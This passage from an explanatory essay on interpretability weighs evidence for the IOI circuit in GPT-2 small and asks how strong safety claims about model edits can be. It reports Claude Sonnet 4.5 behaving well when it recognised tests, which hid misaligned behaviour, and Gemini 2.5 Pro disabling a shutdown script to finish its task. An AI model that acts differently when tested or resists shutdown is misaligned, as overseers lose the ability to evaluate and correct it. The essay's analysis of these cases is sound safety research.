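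A claim of intermediate strength also describes what the heads do: "GPT-2 small solves IOI by detecting the repeated name, turning attention away from it and copying the other name, and these 26 heads carry out the steps."

The evidence partly supports this. It is strongest for the last two steps, where it includes the path patching results and the weight check on the Name Movers. Wang and colleagues also tested what the S-Inhibition heads send, using prompts that separated two possible signals, the repeated name itself and the position where it first occurred. Both affected the Name Movers' attention, but position had the stronger effect. Together they accounted for the whole average difference in attention between the two names.

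Wang and colleagues then traced the position signal to its source. When they patched the Duplicate Token and Induction heads from prompts in which the position differed, the drop in logit difference was at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-Inhibition heads. Patching from prompts with a different name in the same position had less than 8% of that effect. This second patch is close to a control matched to the claim, since it changes the name and keeps the position. The case study on Mechanistic Validity is also wrong to call the connection from the Duplicate Token heads to the S-Inhibition heads an inference from layer order, because Wang and colleagues path-patched that connection.

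Other parts of the middle wording claim more than the evidence supports. The wording leaves out the MLP blocks, there are no weight checks for its first step, and discarding the repeated name gives no answer when both names repeat. Some of the eight Backup heads also don't fit the description. Two copy both names equally, one copies the subject from its first mention, and one seems to track the subjects of clauses.

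This version fits the evidence: "On prompts in which one name repeats, 26 heads in GPT-2 small contribute to a process that signals where that name first occurred, turns attention away from it and copies the other name. The MLP blocks also contribute, and other circuits may be able to perform the same task." The next experiment should use prompts in which both names repeat. Researchers could test whether head 2.2 helps to choose between the names, as Nainani and colleagues suggested, by replacing its output with its output on a prompt that has the names in the opposite order. If the model's choice changes, the description could be extended to these prompts by adding a step.

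The evidence doesn't support the broad wording "The IOI circuit is how language models identify indirect objects." Chen and colleagues found other subgraphs that do the task under zero ablation, so calling this one "the" circuit requires an argument that nobody has made. Results from GPT-2 small also don't justify a claim about "language models" in general. In a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues found heads that directly affected the answer but did not all attend to the two names, which suggested more complex behaviour. Merullo and colleagues later reproduced the circuit in that model. This is more support than the case study's entry of "untested" for other sizes of GPT-2 indicates, but it only extends the claim to a closely related model.

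"Identify indirect objects" is also unsupported, because the algorithm Wang and colleagues describe doesn't use grammatical roles. It discards the name that occurs twice, which in their templates is always the subject. A prompt such as "Mary met John at the store. Mary was thirsty, so he gave a drink to", where the repeated name is the indirect object, would distinguish the two descriptions without an intervention. If the model answers "John", it is probably following repetition. If it answers "Mary", it can do something that the published algorithm doesn't explain.

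Researchers could best test the broad claim by running the missing specificity test, which would ablate the 26 heads and measure the damage on other tasks, both copying and non-copying. They would still need to test other model families to justify the words "language models."

Wang and colleagues did not make the broad claim in their title, which refers to "a circuit" in "GPT-2 small". In the paper, they write that the circuit completes "the bulk" of the task, and they report the tests it failed. Their explanation of how the model performs IOI is closest to the middle wording.

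### Whether usefulness matters more than the exact claim

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) explains why the interpretability team at Google DeepMind has largely stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which researchers can measure on today's models and which track a larger goal, such as making future AI systems safe.

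Their leading example is an audit of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's existing tests had found no misaligned behaviour. Nanda and colleagues say this was because the model had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. A team at Anthropic derived a steering vector for test awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations. The rate of misaligned behaviour then rose to about 8%. This repaired a test that no longer worked, even though the researchers had only a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

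The team also doubts that complete explanations are achievable. Models compensate for interventions, so causal experiments don't give clean information. The post adds that very small models, including GPT-2 small, are so different from current systems that researchers may be studying quirks that don't generalise. If so, even a perfect account of the IOI circuit might have little practical value.

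Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task is informative about the larger goal only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail on the goal. They cite probes that fail on new kinds of data and model edits that stop working when someone rephrases the question. Similarly, the DeepMind team expected probes built on sparse autoencoder features to be more robust on unfamiliar data, but they generally were not.

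The two sides agree about much of this. Nanda and colleagues warn that researchers can overfit to a proxy. For example, a lie detector that only catches explicit admissions would do well on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. They recommend testing on new data and looking for ways a method could succeed on the proxy but fail at the goal. They also accept predicting the effects of interventions as a proxy task, so some tests of a mechanism count as pragmatic work.

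They disagree about how to find out whether a result will transfer. The simplest way is to test it in the new conditions, and when that is possible, no theory of the mechanism can replace the test. For future models, it often isn't possible. A correct account of the mechanism might then help predict where a method will fail, but only if the new model has the same mechanism, which is itself a question of transfer. Joshi and colleagues give conditions under which a result would transfer, and acknowledge that whether deployed models meet them is a practical question.

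The objection is a good reason to use a result without first demanding a full mechanism, but not to word the result loosely. "Subtracting this vector raised the rate of misaligned behaviour in these tests from 0% to about 8%" is a useful claim that doesn't require identifying a circuit. "The model is misaligned 8% of the time when it doesn't know it is being tested" requires more evidence, because subtracting the vector might itself cause some of the behaviour. Nanda and colleagues call this a core difficulty of such work. One control would be to subtract unrelated vectors of the same size.

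### What a local edit and a safety assurance need

Suppose a company appoints a new chief executive, and a developer changes a few of a model's weights so that it gives the new name. The developer has to show that the model now gives that name, that it still does when the question is rephrased, and that its answers about other companies stay the same. Testing related questions would also help, since Makelov and colleagues note that editing one fact often fails to change facts that follow from it.

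The developer needs only the right answer, so they don't have to show that the edited layer stored the old name. An edit that works through a normally dormant pathway would be a serious problem for a paper about where models store facts, but not for the developer. A second circuit for the old name matters only if the model still gives that name on some prompts, which rephrased questions can reveal.

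Joshi and colleagues seem to disagree, because they list knowledge editing as needing the most exact identification of a model's internal variables, more exact than steering needs. Presumably they want an edit to change one fact and leave related facts alone. A developer can check the related facts directly after a single edit, but would need the stronger kind of evidence to guarantee the same result for thousands of future edits without testing each one.

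A safety assurance is usually a claim of this second kind. Suppose a developer finds a set of heads whose removal stops a model from lying on every test prompt, removes them, and announces that the model can no longer deceive its users. The edit may be as small as the one that changed a name, but the claim covers untested prompts, including ones that people write to defeat the edit. A backup circuit that becomes active on one prompt in a thousand would make the announcement false, even though it would hardly affect an average.

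More testing helps only slowly. If a model passes $n$ independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 clean tests, the failure rate could still be 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a day for a model that answers a million prompts a day. That limit applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the tests. A stronger claim would need evidence that no other pathway can produce the behaviour, that the removed heads have the same function on unfamiliar prompts, and that later training doesn't restore the behaviour. No circuit study discussed so far comes close to providing this evidence for a full-sized language model. The developer should therefore claim only that the model did not lie in 3,000 tests of a stated kind. A developer who needs more protection should add safeguards that don't depend on the circuit.

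Explaining a harmful action after the fact also takes strong evidence. In a companion post, Google DeepMind's team repeats that near-complete understanding isn't necessary for impact, but it also wants to be able to determine rigorously why a model took such an action. One of its investigations shows how much can depend on the wording of instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning and suspected a conflict between two instructions. The model always complied after the team added a sentence saying that shutdown took absolute precedence.

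The team concludes that the model "was simply confused", which is plausible and supported by the written reasoning. But a model that preferred to finish its task, and gave way only to the strongest instruction, would have behaved the same way. The experiment itself supports the narrower claim that a clearer instruction stopped the model from resisting shutdown in this environment. A developer can act on that by rewriting the prompt. Someone deciding whether to trust the model in a different environment would first have to rule out a preference for finishing the task.
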